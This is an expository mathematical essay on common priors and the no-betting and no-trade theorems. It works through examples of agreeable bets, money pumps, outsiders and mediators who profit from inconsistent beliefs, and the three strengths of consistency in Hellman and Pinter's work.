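To prove that g cannot be positive, we would need non-negative weights, not all zero, that make every f cancel when we add up the weighted constraints. For the four boxes in turn, this requires a₁/2 = b₁/2, a₁/2 = b₂, a₂/2 = 0 and a₂/2 = b₁/2. The left-hand sides are a weighted sum of Anne's types, and the right-hand sides are a weighted sum of Bob's. Suitable weights would make these two sums equal, and scaling either one so that its entries add up to 1 would give a common prior. The only solution is zero for every weight, so there is an agreeable bet, and we can make g as large as we like by raising the stakes.

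If no payoff can be larger than 1, the programme also finds the best bet. Adding twice each of the first three constraints to the fourth gives f₃ ≥ 7g, so g is at most 1/7. The payoffs (3/7, −1/7, 1, −5/7) achieve this, giving every type an expected gain of exactly 1/7. Hellman and Pintér's bet does almost as well, since it guarantees an expected gain of 1/8 of its largest payoff.

*A Converse to the Agreement Theorem* (Feinberg 1995) reaches the theorem through zero-sum games. To see how a game can help, suppose one player chooses a bet with payoffs between −1 and 1. Her opponent chooses a person and one of that person's types, and pays her whatever that type expects to gain from the bet. She can guarantee herself a positive amount exactly when an agreeable bet exists. If she can't, then by the minimax theorem her opponent can choose types at random, with probabilities that leave no bet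 with a positive average payoff for her. Using these probabilities as weights, we can add up Anne's types, and do the same for Bob's. If the two sums differed, some bet between Anne and Bob would have a positive average payoff, so the sums must be equal. The same argument applies to everyone else, and scaling the shared sum so that its entries total 1 gives a common prior.

### Likelihood ratios around a cycle

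We can test for a common prior more directly when every type gives positive probability to every state in its cell. If Anne cannot tell two states apart, the ratio of their probabilities in her type must be the same as in any prior that gives her cell positive probability. We can therefore move from state to state, multiplying by one person's ratio at each step. If a common prior exists, the product is the probability of the last state divided by that of the first, so it must be 1 around any cycle that returns to its starting state.

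Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, also prove the converse for state spaces in which every state can be reached from every other. If every cycle has a product of 1, we can assign one state a weight of 1 and every other state the product of the ratios along any route to it. All routes to a state give it the same weight, and scaling the weights to sum to 1 gives a common prior. Harsanyi used a condition of this kind in his papers on types, and José Rodrigues-Neto extended it to general state spaces in 2009.

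In the three-box example, Carol thinks box 2 is half as likely as box 1, Anne thinks box 3 is half as likely as box 2, and Bob thinks box 1 is half as likely as box 3. The product of these three ratios is 1/8, but a common prior would make it 1, so there is no common prior.

In *Countable spaces and common priors*, Hellman (2013) turns such a cycle into an agreeable bet. His example has the same cells as the four-box example but different probabilities. Anne thinks box 2 is seven times as likely as box 1, and box 4 four times as likely as box 3. Bob thinks box 3 is three times as likely as box 2, and boxes 1 and 4 are equally likely. Multiplying the first three ratios makes box 4 eighty-four times as likely as box 1, which contradicts the last ratio.

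To build the bet, let Anne promise Bob 21 if the prize is in box 1. She breaks even if he promises her 3 in box 2, which she thinks seven times as likely. He then needs only 1 from her in box 3, and she needs only 1/4 from him in box 4. To make up for that, Bob needs 1/4 in box 1, where he is already due to receive 21. There is plenty left over, so they can raise the payments along the way until everyone expects a gain. Hellman's own bet, scaled up to whole numbers, gives Anne (−21, 6, −6, 2). Her expected gains are 21/8 and 2/5, and Bob's are 19/2 in boxes 1 and 4 and 3 in boxes 2 and 3. (The printed example attaches the last two payoffs to the wrong states.)

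Hellman adds any states outside the cycle one at a time. Someone who already expects a gain in her cell can accept a small loss at a new state in the same cell, and her payment there gives the others a gain. Types that give some states zero probability need separate treatment, but the method still works. This procedure takes any finite type space and produces either a common prior or an agreeable bet, without using a separation theorem. Linear programming can do this too, but a cycle also shows which of the people's judgements clash.

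### How special common priors are

In Hellman and Pintér's four-box example, if Bob thought boxes 2 and 3 equally likely, all the ratios would be 1 and the uniform distribution would be a common prior. With any other split between those two boxes, even 51 to 49, he and Anne have no common prior.

Hellman and Samet generalise this by keeping everyone's cells fixed and varying the types. How many choices of types have a common prior depends on whether the cells are "tight". If every state can be reached from every other, this means that no cell can be split without cutting off some states from others. When the cells are tight, there are no cycles on which the types could conflict, so every choice of types has a common prior. When they are not, the choices that have a common prior are "nowhere dense", meaning that any range of types contains a smaller range in which no choice has a common prior.

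For n people and m states that are all connected in this way, we can test for tightness by counting the cells. The total is at most (n − 1)m + 1, with equality exactly when the cells are tight. In the four-box example Anne and Bob have four cells between them, but tightness needs five. If Bob also learned to tell box 1 from box 4, there would be five cells and only one route between any two boxes. Then (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) would be a common prior, even if he remained certain of box 2 in the cell that was not split.

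Counting free choices also shows why common priors are rare in the original example. Each of the four cells contains two boxes, so four numbers fix all the types. A distribution over four boxes has only three free numbers. The types that come from common priors therefore form a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space.

Harsanyi's type spaces have a state for every combination of the players' types. Hellman and Samet show that the cells in these spaces are never tight, unless there is only one player or one state. So in these standard models of game theory, only exceptional choices of types have a common prior.

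This shows that assuming a common prior restricts beliefs severely, so the assumption needs an argument such as Harsanyi's to support it. It does not show that common priors are implausible, because people's beliefs are not random points in a space of types. If people start from the same distribution and condition on what they learn, their ratios will satisfy the cycle condition exactly, however small the set of types that satisfy it.

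When people's beliefs are close to having a common prior, an agreeable bet can offer them only a small expected gain. If Bob splits boxes 2 and 3 by 51 to 49, the linear programme shows that the best bet guarantees each person an expected gain of only about half a per cent of the largest payoff. Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* proves a general result of this kind. It defines a distance between a type space and the nearest case with a common prior, and shows that this distance limits the gain that everyone can commonly expect, relative to the size of the bet. The distance never increases as people get more information.

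### People who are cautious about probabilities

So far we have assumed that everyone cares only about expected money. A risk-averse person will also accept a favourable bet if the stakes are small enough, provided her initial wealth is certain and her utility changes smoothly with money. Risk-averse people who assign different probabilities to rain should therefore still want to bet with each other. Billot and colleagues point out that people bet much less than this suggests.

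They explain this by giving each person a set of probability distributions rather than one. Each person judges an option by its lowest expected utility across her set. Suppose that Anne's probabilities for rain range from 0.55 to 0.8 and Bob's from 0.3 to 0.6. Anne will buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains only for less than 0.55, and Bob will sell one only for more than 0.6. Their opinions differ, but no price suits them both, which Billot and colleagues describe as a "grey area" between agreeing and disagreeing. If Bob's range stopped at 0.5, any price between 0.5 and 0.55 would suit them both.

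Their theorem covers any number of people and assumes that total wealth is the same in every state, so only betting can make anyone's wealth uncertain. Each person has a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all of which give every state positive probability. People whose initial wealth is certain then have no reason to bet if and only if their sets share at least one distribution.

A shared distribution rules out betting because replacing each person's uncertain wealth with its expected value under that distribution leaves total wealth unchanged and makes every risk-averse person who was bearing risk better off. Conversely, if the sets share no distribution, the separation theorem gives payoffs that sum to zero and have a positive expected value under every distribution in each bettor's set. If the stakes are small enough, every bettor prefers the bet to certain wealth.

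Nobody has private information in this model, but its mathematics is almost the same as the no-betting theorem's. An agreeable bet must give Anne an expected gain under each of her types, and therefore under every distribution in their convex hull. If she cared only about money and used that hull as her set of distributions before learning anything, she would accept exactly the same bets.

Billot and colleagues count the rarity of betting as evidence against the view that people have a single probability for everything. This seems to me weak evidence, since arranging a bet takes effort and the person offering it may know more than the person accepting. *Trade with Heterogeneous Multiple Priors* (Kajii and Ui, 2004) allows for both private information and sets of distributions.

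### Betting and trading

Writers often use "no betting" and "no trade" for the same result. Morris originally reserved "betting" for the case where people care only about expected money, but he notes that "no trade" has since become the standard name for the result in that case too.

The classical no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982, instead starts with people who have already made every exchange that would benefit them all. It concerns whether new private information can lead them to trade again. If Anne and Bob disagree about rain but have already bet as much on it as they wish, their disagreement alone gives them no reason to bet again.

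When there is no common prior, the no-betting theorem guarantees an agreeable bet. Gizatulina and Hellman (2019), in *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, show that speculative trade is nevertheless impossible if everyone's rationality is common knowledge. But if even one party thinks there is a slight chance that the other is irrational, both may find a trade acceptable.

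## An outsider who profits from everyone

If everyone expects a gain from a bet, a third party can charge for arranging it. Suppose that n people have an agreeable bet, and let a be the smallest gain that any of them expects at any state. This minimum exists because there are finitely many types. An outsider can charge each person a fee of a for her side of the bet, and nobody will expect a loss at any state. The payments between the people cancel, so the outsider earns na whatever the true state is.

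In the four-box example, Anne receives (2, −1, 4, −3), Bob receives the opposite, and the smallest gain that either of them expects is 1/2. After each has paid 1/2, their payoffs are:

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Bob | −2.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Anne expects to break even whatever she learns. Bob expects to break even if the prize is in box 1 or 4, and to gain 1/2 if it is in box 2 or 3, because he is then certain that it is in box 2. The outsider collects 1 wherever the prize is. With a fee of 0.4, the outsider would still collect 0.8, and Anne and Bob would both expect a gain in every state. The outsider must know what Anne and Bob would believe in every state, but doesn't need an opinion about where the prize is.

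Morris uses a higher fee, equal to each type's expected gain. Bob then pays 1 instead of 1/2 when the prize is in box 2 or 3, which raises the outsider's profit in those cases to 1.5.

Suppose an outsider makes a profit of at least d > 0 in every state from n people, none of whom expects a loss. If the outsider divides the whole profit equally among them, their payoffs sum to zero and each expects to gain at least d/n. This is an agreeable bet, so an outsider can make a sure profit only when the people could have bet with each other.

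The outsider cannot make a sure profit from one customer. A sure profit from Anne alone would require her payoff to be negative at every state, but then each of her types would expect a loss and refuse the bet. In the three-box example with Carol, two customers are not enough either, because each pair has a common prior. All three together have an agreeable bet with a smallest expected gain of 2/3, so the outsider can earn 2.

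### Common priors and money pumps

A semi-bet is one from which nobody ever expects a loss. A distribution is a money pump if some semi-bet has a negative expected total payoff under that distribution. Hellman and Pintér state a theorem of alternatives for several people: with finitely many states, every distribution is either a common prior or a money pump, but not both.

Suppose first that p is a common prior. As in the one-person case, everyone's expected payoff from a semi-bet is at least zero under p, because p is an average of each person's types. The expected total is therefore also at least zero, so p is not a money pump.

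Now suppose that p is not a common prior. Then there is at least one person, say Bob, for whom p is not a prior. By the one-person theorem, some payoff f has a negative expected value under p although none of Bob's types expects a loss from it. Give f to Bob and nothing to anyone else. This is a semi-bet with a negative expected total, so p is a money pump. (The printed proof again leaves out this half.)

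The uniform distribution over the four boxes is a prior for Anne but not for Bob, who never gives box 3 any probability. He will therefore promise, for nothing in return, to pay 1 if the prize is in box 3. Someone who holds the uniform distribution expects to gain 1/4 from his promise.

For any group of people and any finite state space, the following three statements are either all true or all false:

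- There is no common prior.
- There is an agreeable bet.
- Every distribution is a money pump.

The first implies the second by Samet's separation argument. The second implies the third because the bet's total after fees is negative at every state, and therefore its expected total is negative under every distribution. The third implies the first because a common prior is never a money pump.

The definition allows a different semi-bet for each distribution. For example, Bob's promise earns nothing according to someone who is sure the prize is not in box 3. The equivalence shows that if every distribution is a money pump, a single semi-bet works against all of them, namely the agreeable bet with the fees deducted.

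Hellman and Pintér's own example of a money pump needs correcting. The 2024 paper gives Anne (3/2, −3/2, 7/2, −7/2) and Bob the opposite. These payoffs sum to zero at every state, so their expected total is zero under every distribution, rather than negative. *Consistencies of Beliefs* (Hellman and Pintér, January 2025 version) changes Bob's payoffs to (−3/2, 1/2, −7/2, 7/2). The total is then (0, −1, 0, 0), and its expected value under the uniform distribution is −1/4, as the example requires. These payoffs work only against distributions that give box 2 some probability, whereas the payoffs with the 1/2 fee work against all distributions.

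Morris treats the outsider as one more person, who has learned nothing and so has a single type. Her only prior is the distribution she holds, so the enlarged group has a common prior only if everyone else's types also fit that distribution. This makes the money-pump theorem a special case of the no-betting theorem.

### Tickets on one event

So far the outsider could offer any payoff at any state. Now suppose the outsider can trade only tickets that pay 1 if a particular event E happens. Each person trades at a price equal to her current probability for E, and the outsider may vary the number of tickets with what that person has learned.

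In the four-box example, no single ticket at a fixed price gives Anne and Bob an agreeable bet, but the outsider can still make a sure profit from tickets on "box 2 or 4". Anne sells three tickets at 1/2 each if the prize is in box 1 or 2, and seven at the same price if it is in box 3 or 4. Bob buys five tickets, paying 1/2 each if the prize is in box 1 or 4, and 1 each if it is in box 2 or 3. Their combined losses in boxes 1 to 4 are 1, 1.5, 1.5 and 1, the same as with Morris's fee.

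By Gordan's theorem, the outsider has no sure profit from tickets on E if and only if some distribution gives E the same probability as each person's type does, conditional on every cell to which the distribution gives positive probability. This distribution need not agree with anyone's beliefs about other events.

Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, ask when two people can satisfy this condition while always agreeing about E. They fix the event and the two information partitions, but not the types. They then look for types with a common prior that make it common knowledge that both people give E the same probability p, strictly between 0 and 1.

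In their first example, each of two firms knows only whether it has made a profit itself. The firms can always agree on the probability that both made a profit or both made a loss. For example, if all four combinations of profit and loss are equally likely, each firm always gives this event a probability of 1/2. But they cannot always agree on a positive probability that firm 1 made a loss and firm 2 made a profit, because if firm 1 has made a profit, it knows that this did not happen and gives it a probability of 0.

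With finitely many states, agreement is possible if and only if, at some state, it is common knowledge that neither person can tell whether E happened. To see why this condition is enough, we start from such a state, and we can suppose that E happened there. Anne cannot rule out some state where E did not happen. At that state, Bob cannot rule out one where it did. If we continue in this way, we must eventually return to a state we have visited, because there are only finitely many. This gives a loop that alternates between states where E happened and states where it did not. We give each state on the loop weight p if E happened there and 1 − p if it did not. Each of Anne's and Bob's cells that the loop visits contains equally many of the loop's states of each kind, so E has probability p in all of these cells.

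Two people who always give E the same probability are therefore safe from an outsider who trades only tickets on E, but three people are not. Suppose that Anne, Bob and Carol have voted on a motion. They know that the vote was not unanimous, but each knows only her or his own vote. However they voted, they all think the motion is equally likely to have passed or failed. An outsider has everyone who voted yes sell a ticket on "the motion passed" for 1/2, and everyone who voted no buy one for 1/2. If the motion passed, two of them sold tickets and one bought, so together they lose 1/2. If it failed, one sold and two bought tickets that are now worthless, so together they again lose 1/2. Their mistake is to ignore their own votes, because two of the three voters are always on the winning side when the vote is not unanimous.

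An outsider can exploit even two people when there are infinitely many states. In another of Lehrer and Samet's examples, each firm's profit can be any integer, and E is the event that firm 2's profit is higher. Neither firm can ever tell whether E has occurred. No common prior lets them always give E the same probability p, as an outsider's trades show. Let g be a strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1. If firm 1 has profit i, it buys g(i) tickets at price p, and if firm 2 has profit j, it sells g(j − 1/2) tickets, also at p. When i is at least j, the firms together have bought more tickets than they sold, and the tickets are worthless. When i is less than j, they have sold more than they bought, and the tickets pay out. Together they lose in every state, although the loss can be arbitrarily small. If a common prior of the ordinary kind existed, their expected total loss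 under it would be zero, because every ticket is fair, but also positive, because they always lose.

### Bets on what players do

In these trades the number of tickets depends on what a person has learned, which an outsider may be unable to check. People's actions are usually easier to check. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) consider an observer who bets with the players of a game on the actions they choose. They assume that the payoffs are common knowledge and that the players care only about expected money.

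One of their examples is the following game, in which Anne chooses a row and Bob a column. Her payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

If Anne chooses Top, she must expect it to pay at least as much as Middle would. She should therefore accept a side bet in which she receives whatever Top pays and gives up whatever Middle would have paid. If Anne chooses Top or Bottom, the observer offers her such a swap against each of her other two options, and does the same for Bob if he chooses Left or Right.

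Suppose they choose Top and Left. Anne receives 0 twice and gives up 5 and 7, so she loses 12. Bob receives 7 twice and gives up 5 and 0, so he gains 9, and the observer keeps the remaining 3. The observer gains 3 whenever neither player chooses the middle option, 1 when exactly one does, and nothing when they choose Middle and Centre.

Each player can individually justify choosing one of the outer options. Anne's best choice is Top if she expects Bob to choose Right, and Bottom if she expects Left. Bob's best choice is Left if he expects Anne to choose Top, and Right if he expects Bottom. But a player who chooses an outer option is relying on outguessing the other, and the observer profits because the two players cannot both guess correctly.

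Nau and McCardle call an outcome jointly coherent if no set of these swaps gives the observer a gain there without risking a loss at another outcome. They prove that an outcome is jointly coherent if and only if it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a distribution over the outcomes such that, if someone draws an outcome from it and privately tells each player her part, no player expects to do better by choosing something else. The proof uses a variant of Farkas' lemma. The outcomes are the rows, the swaps are the columns, and the multipliers that rule out a profit are the probabilities of a correlated equilibrium.

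The common prior here is the equilibrium distribution, which follows from the theorem instead of being assumed. This seems a real advantage over assuming that players start with the same beliefs, but the conclusion is also weaker. The players have to choose *as if* they shared a correlated equilibrium, and their actual beliefs may differ from it. Nau and McCardle remove this difference by having each player also name exact prices for bets on the others' choices, conditional on her own. The equilibrium then has to reproduce those prices.

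A game always has at least one jointly coherent outcome, so this observer can never profit at every outcome. Whatever swaps the observer proposes, each player can randomise so that, on average, she gives up each option's payoff as often as she receives it. Her expected loss is then zero whatever the others do. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* extends the approach to players with private information.

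In 2009, Barelli used bets on actions to weaken the common-prior condition. As Hellman and Pintér describe his paper, he objects that the usual bets depend on beliefs about beliefs, which may be impossible to verify. He therefore considers an outsider who offers bets on the outcomes of a game, and calls a distribution action-consistent if it ensures that the players never lose to a money pump made of such bets. Every common prior is action-consistent, but so are some other distributions. In the four-box example, if Anne and Bob each have only one possible action, every bet on their actions pays a fixed amount. Neither will accept a fixed loss, so the outsider cannot profit even though Anne and Bob have no common prior.

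### A mediator who sees only beliefs

Arieli and colleagues study a mediator who sees only the probability each person assigns to a yes answer to some question. The mediator also knows how often each combination of these probabilities occurs, but not what information produced them or what the people think about each other's opinions. The distribution of combinations is feasible if some common prior and some private information would produce it.

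For one person, any distribution of her probabilities is feasible as long as its average equals her prior probability. For several people, meeting this condition may not be enough to make the distribution feasible, and the mediator can then make a profit.

Suppose Anne and Bob each say 0.9 half the time and 0.1 half the time, and they say the same thing 60 per cent of the time. The mediator trades tickets that pay 1 if the answer is yes. She sells one to Anne for 0.9 when Anne says 0.9, and buys one from Bob for 0.1 when Bob says 0.1. On average this brings in 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4. She sells a ticket without buying one only when both say 0.9, which happens 30 per cent of the time, and then she pays out at most 1. In all other cases she has bought at least as many tickets as she has sold, so she can cover any payout. Her average profit is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, whatever the answers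 are. If the beliefs came from a common prior, trades at each person's own probability would have an average profit of zero, so these beliefs can't have come from one. Such beliefs become possible under a common prior once Anne and Bob say the same thing at least 80 per cent of the time.

In general, the mediator sells aᵢ(xᵢ) tickets to person i when that person's probability is xᵢ, with negative numbers for purchases. If she has sold more tickets than she has bought, the worst answer for her is yes, and she pays 1 for each extra ticket. Otherwise the worst answer is no, and she pays nothing. Her profit is therefore at least

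Σ aᵢ(xᵢ)xᵢ − max(0, Σ aᵢ(xᵢ)).

Arieli and colleagues prove that a distribution of beliefs is feasible if and only if no such scheme makes the average of this quantity positive. For two people, we only need to check schemes like the one above, in which the mediator sells single tickets to one person and buys single tickets from the other. Philip Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera had found an equivalent condition in 1995.

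With three people, checking each pair is not enough. Suppose Anne and Bob each receive an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes exactly when the two numbers sum to more than 1. If Anne's number is x, the chance that Bob's is above 1 − x is x, so her probability for yes equals her own number. The same holds for Bob, so their probabilities are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Three people's probabilities cannot be like this, because a mediator could then profit by selling a ticket to everyone whose probability is at least 2/3 and buying one from everyone whose probability is at most 1/3. On average, she would take in 2/3 and pay out at most 5/9, for a profit of at least 1/9.

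Feasibility is a much weaker condition than having a common prior for a whole type space, which also specifies what people believe about each other's information. In the voting example, all three people always say 1/2. Three people who knew nothing would say the same, so the beliefs are feasible. A mediator who sees only these probabilities cannot tell the yes voters from the no voters, but an outsider who can base contracts on the votes makes a sure profit.

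Morris derives Arieli and colleagues' theorem from the no-betting theorem when there are finitely many combinations of beliefs, and extends it from yes-or-no questions to any finite number of answers. He first gives the outsider a distribution over the answers and the beliefs, but lets each person's contract depend only on the answer and her own belief. The outsider then cannot expect a profit exactly when, given any one person's belief, the outsider's probabilities for the answers match that belief. This condition does not involve people's beliefs about one another. Morris then supposes the outsider knows only how often each combination of beliefs occurs. By the minimax theorem, some way of assigning answers to the combinations fits a common prior exactly when the outsider cannot expect a profit against the worst answer for each combination.

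*Common priors, Duality, and No-Trade* (Corrao and Morris, 2021) covers actions and reported beliefs with one theorem. The outsider sees only a label for each person, such as an action or a probability, and people with different beliefs may have the same label. The outsider makes "cautious" offers, which at least break even in expectation for the person under every belief that fits the label, so everyone with that label will accept. A distribution over states and labels fits a common prior if and only if no cautious offer gives the outsider an expected profit under it. If the labels are probabilities for a yes-or-no question and the outsider does not know the answer, the theorem leads to Arieli and colleagues' condition. If the labels are actions, the distributions that leave the outsider no expected profit are the Bayes correlated equilibria, which generalise correlated equilibria to games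 whose payoffs depend on an unknown state.

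## Three strengths of consistency and the bets that match them

All these results depend on whether people's types fit a common prior, but authors define "common prior" differently. Samet counts any distribution that is, for each person, an average of that person's types, even if it gives most of those types no probability. Morris also requires it to give every type of every person a positive probability. Both prove that either a common prior or a bet exists, but their theorems involve different bets.

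Adding a fifth box to the four-box example shows how much Samet's definition allows. If the prize is in the fifth box, Anne and Bob both know it. The four boxes alone had no common prior, but the five boxes have one, which puts probability 1 on box 5. This prior reproduces both people's types in the only cells to which it gives any weight. No bet is agreeable any longer, because if the prize is in box 5, both people know what they will receive, and they cannot both gain. But if the prize is in one of the first four boxes, Anne and Bob still both want the old bet, and this is common knowledge.

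### Self-contained parts

Boxes 1 to 4 form a self-contained part of the state space, meaning that at every state in it, everyone is certain that the true state is in that part. Hellman and Pintér call any non-empty set of states with this property a common certainty component. Box 5 is another, and so is the whole space.

A set of states is self-contained if nobody at a state in the set gives positive probability to a state outside it. Aumann's test for common knowledge is stricter, because each person's information must exclude the states outside the set, and it is not enough that she gives them zero probability. A self-contained set can therefore be smaller than any event that is common knowledge.

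At any state in the part, everyone's type puts all its probability inside the part, so we can delete the other states and still have a type space. If this smaller space has a common prior, we can extend it to a common prior for the whole space by giving every deleted state probability zero, however much people disagree at those states. Conversely, if a common prior for the whole space gives a part positive probability, conditioning it on that part produces a common prior for the part.

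### Three conditions and three bets

Hellman and Pintér distinguish three conditions on beliefs. Each row of the table is a theorem of alternatives for finitely many states. The condition on the left fails exactly when the bet in the middle exists, and exactly when every distribution on the right is a money pump.

| Condition on beliefs | Bet | Money pumps |
|---|---|---|
| There is a common prior | Agreeable: everyone expects a gain at every state | Every distribution |
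| There is a common prior with weight on every self-contained part | Weakly agreeable: everyone expects a gain throughout some self-contained part, and nobody expects a loss elsewhere | Every distribution with weight on every self-contained part |
| There is a common prior with full support, which gives weight to every type of every person | Acceptable: nobody expects a loss at any state, and somebody expects a gain at some state | Every distribution with weight on every type |

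The conditions become harder to meet further down the table, and the bets become easier to find. A prior with full support gives weight to every self-contained part, because the people in a part have types that are certain of it. Every agreeable bet is weakly agreeable, and every weakly agreeable bet is acceptable. (The 2024 paper's definition of a weakly agreeable bet omits the condition that nobody expects a loss elsewhere, so some bets that meet it are not acceptable. Hellman and Pintér later added the condition.)

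The money pumps follow from the earlier result that every distribution is either a common prior or a money pump. If any distribution that gives weight to every type is a common prior, then there is a common prior with full support. Otherwise, all such distributions are money pumps. The same argument works for distributions that give weight to every self-contained part.

### Agreement in only one part

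Hellman and Pintér separate the first two conditions with an example in which Anne and Bob have the same information. Both learn whether the prize is in the first pair of boxes (1 and 2) or the second (3 and 4). If it is in the first pair, both think the two boxes equally likely. If it is in the second, Anne again thinks the two equally likely, but Bob is certain that it is in box 3.

The only common prior is (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0). It gives no weight to the part containing boxes 3 and 4, because Anne needs equal weights on those two boxes while Bob needs all the weight on box 3.

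No bet is agreeable, because Anne and Bob have the same type in boxes 1 and 2, and whatever one expects to gain there, the other expects to lose. But a bet can be weakly agreeable. Suppose Anne receives (0, 0, −1, 2) and Bob receives the opposite. Nobody pays anything in boxes 1 and 2, and in boxes 3 and 4 Anne expects to gain (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2 and Bob expects to gain 1.

An outsider who charges each of them 1/2 when the prize is in box 3 or 4 earns 1 in that case and nothing otherwise. Someone who holds the common prior expects no profit from this, but anyone who gives boxes 3 and 4 some probability expects one. In the four-box example with no common prior, an outsider could make a profit wherever the prize was.

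### A promise that seems to cost nothing

A second example shows that weight on every self-contained part does not guarantee full support. Anne can recognise box 1 and box 4, but she cannot tell box 2 from box 3 and thinks them equally likely. Bob learns only which pair of boxes contains the prize, 1 and 2 or 3 and 4. He is certain that it is in box 1 in the first case and in box 4 in the second.

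| Where the prize is | Anne's type | Bob's type |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Box 2 | (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Box 3 | (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Box 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

If the prize is in box 2 or 3, Bob is certain of something false. His information does not exclude the true box, but he gives it probability zero.

The self-contained parts are box 1, box 4, those two boxes together, and the whole space. Box 1 is self-contained because if the prize is there, both people are certain of it. Boxes 2 and 3 are not a self-contained part, since Bob would be certain that the prize was elsewhere. Self-contained parts therefore need not divide up the state space, although Hellman and Pintér say that, loosely speaking, they do. Information alone connects all four boxes, so the only event that is ever common knowledge is that the prize is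 in some box.

The common priors are the distributions (w, 0, 0, 1 − w). If w is strictly between 0 and 1, the distribution gives weight to every self-contained part, so no bet can be weakly agreeable. We can also see this directly, because every part contains box 1 or box 4, and in each of these boxes Anne and Bob have the same type, so they cannot both expect a gain.

But no common prior gives any weight to Anne's middle type. Suppose Bob promises to pay Anne 1 if the prize is in box 2 or 3, so that she receives (0, 1, 1, 0). The bet is acceptable because Bob never expects to pay, and Anne is sure of gaining 1 whenever she has her middle type. Bob's promise is also a money pump against any distribution that gives box 2 or 3 some probability.

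Anne cannot share her gain with Bob. He places no value on money she promises him if the prize is in box 2 or 3. If the prize is in box 1 or 4, she knows where it is, so any payment to him there would be a loss to her. Bob can therefore accept only out of indifference, and even the smallest cost of making the bet would make him refuse. An acceptable bet is thus much weaker evidence than an agreeable one that people will trade.

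### What full support adds

Whenever every self-contained part has a common prior but no common prior has full support, someone has a mistaken certainty like Bob's. At some state, one person thinks that state is possible while another gives it zero probability.

To prove this, suppose that a common prior p gives weight to every part but none to some cell of Anne's. Start from a state that Anne thinks possible in that cell, and keep moving to states that somebody at the current one thinks possible. The states along all such routes form a self-contained part, so some route eventually enters the set of states to which p gives weight. Suppose that Bob's beliefs allow the first step into this set. Both ends of the step lie in one of his cells, and p gives that cell positive probability, so his type there is p conditioned on the cell. That type gives no probability to the state before the step,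 because p gives it none. But somebody else thinks that state possible, namely Anne if it is the starting state, and otherwise whoever's beliefs allowed the previous step.

Conversely, a common prior with full support rules out such disagreements. If the prior gives weight to Anne's cell and she thinks a state possible, then the prior also gives weight to that state. Bob's type at that state comes from conditioning the same prior, so he must think the state possible too.

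Full support therefore holds exactly when every self-contained part has a common prior and nobody at a state rules it out while somebody else there thinks it possible. If the second condition fails, the person who rules the state out can promise the other person money in that state at no expected cost. Strict coherence similarly forbids a single person from accepting bets that may lose and cannot win.

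### Where the proofs differ

The two examples show why one kind of separation cannot prove all three theorems. When there is no common prior, strong separation gives everyone a gain at every state, as in Gordan's theorem.

When people have a common prior without full support, their sets of priors intersect, so no hyperplane can leave a gap between them. In the second example, Anne's priors form a triangle whose corners are her three types. Bob's priors form the edge of that triangle between (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The payoff (0, 1, 1, 0) defines a plane that contains this edge but leaves Anne's middle type on one side, so the plane separates the two sets properly but not strongly.

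A common prior has full support exactly when it lies in the relative interior of everyone's set of priors. In the example, the relative interior of Bob's set is the edge without its endpoints, and the relative interior of Anne's set is the triangle without its edges, so they have no point in common.

Suppose there are two people, Anne and Bob, and the relative interiors of their sets of priors do not meet. Then a hyperplane properly separates the two sets, and subtracting a constant gives a payoff f whose expected value is at least zero under each of Anne's types and at most zero under each of Bob's. Because the sets do not both lie inside the hyperplane, f has a nonzero expected value under at least one type, so paying f to Anne and −f to Bob is an acceptable bet. This separation argument is the geometric form of Stiemke's theorem. Conversely, a common prior with full support rules out acceptable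 bets by the same averaging argument as for agreeable bets, because any type that expects a gain has positive probability.

With more people, we can again use Samet's two sets of lists, but we must change the second set, which repeats a single distribution. If some state has probability zero for every type, a hyperplane may separate the two sets properly just by giving that state a negative total payoff, which brings nobody an expected gain. We avoid this by letting the second set contain every list that repeats a single vector, whether or not the vector is a distribution. This set is a linear subspace, and a linear function bounded above on a subspace must be zero there, so the payoffs sum to zero at every state. Since the separation is proper, some list of priors has a positive total expected gain. Side payments then ensure that no type expects a loss, and at least one type still expects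 a gain. Hellman and Pintér also use proper separation for this theorem.

The theorem about weakly agreeable bets follows from the no-betting theorem, without a new kind of separation. If some self-contained part has no common prior, the no-betting theorem gives an agreeable bet on that part, and we set all payoffs outside it to zero. Anyone whose cell overlaps the part is certain of the part and so expects a gain, while everyone else expects zero. If every part has a common prior, we can average these priors with positive weights, since there are finitely many parts, to get a common prior for the whole space that puts positive probability on each part.

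The theorem on families of rows that Border takes from Morris's 1994 paper covers all three cases. Here the rows are people's types and the columns are bets. For any family of sets of types, either some bet gives no type an expected loss and every type in one of the sets an expected gain, or some common prior gives weight to each set. The bet is agreeable if the only set contains all the types, weakly agreeable if there is one set for each self-contained part, containing the types that people have there, and acceptable if each type has its own set.

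### What a modeller takes on

Samet asks whether the types could have come from a single distribution, and ignoring some types does not make the answer wrong. But a modeller who assumes only that some common prior exists cannot conclude that people will refuse to bet at the true state. In the first example, Anne and Bob have a common prior and will still bet if the prize is in box 3.

Applying Aumann's agreement theorem everywhere requires a common prior that puts positive weight on every self-contained part. If it is common knowledge in some part that Anne gives an event a higher probability than Bob does, a ticket on the event that is valid only in that part is weakly agreeable. Hellman and Pintér associate this condition on the prior with Aumann's paper. Aumann himself assumed that every overlap between one of Anne's cells and one of Bob's has positive probability. This assumption implies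 full support and is stronger than the theorem needs.

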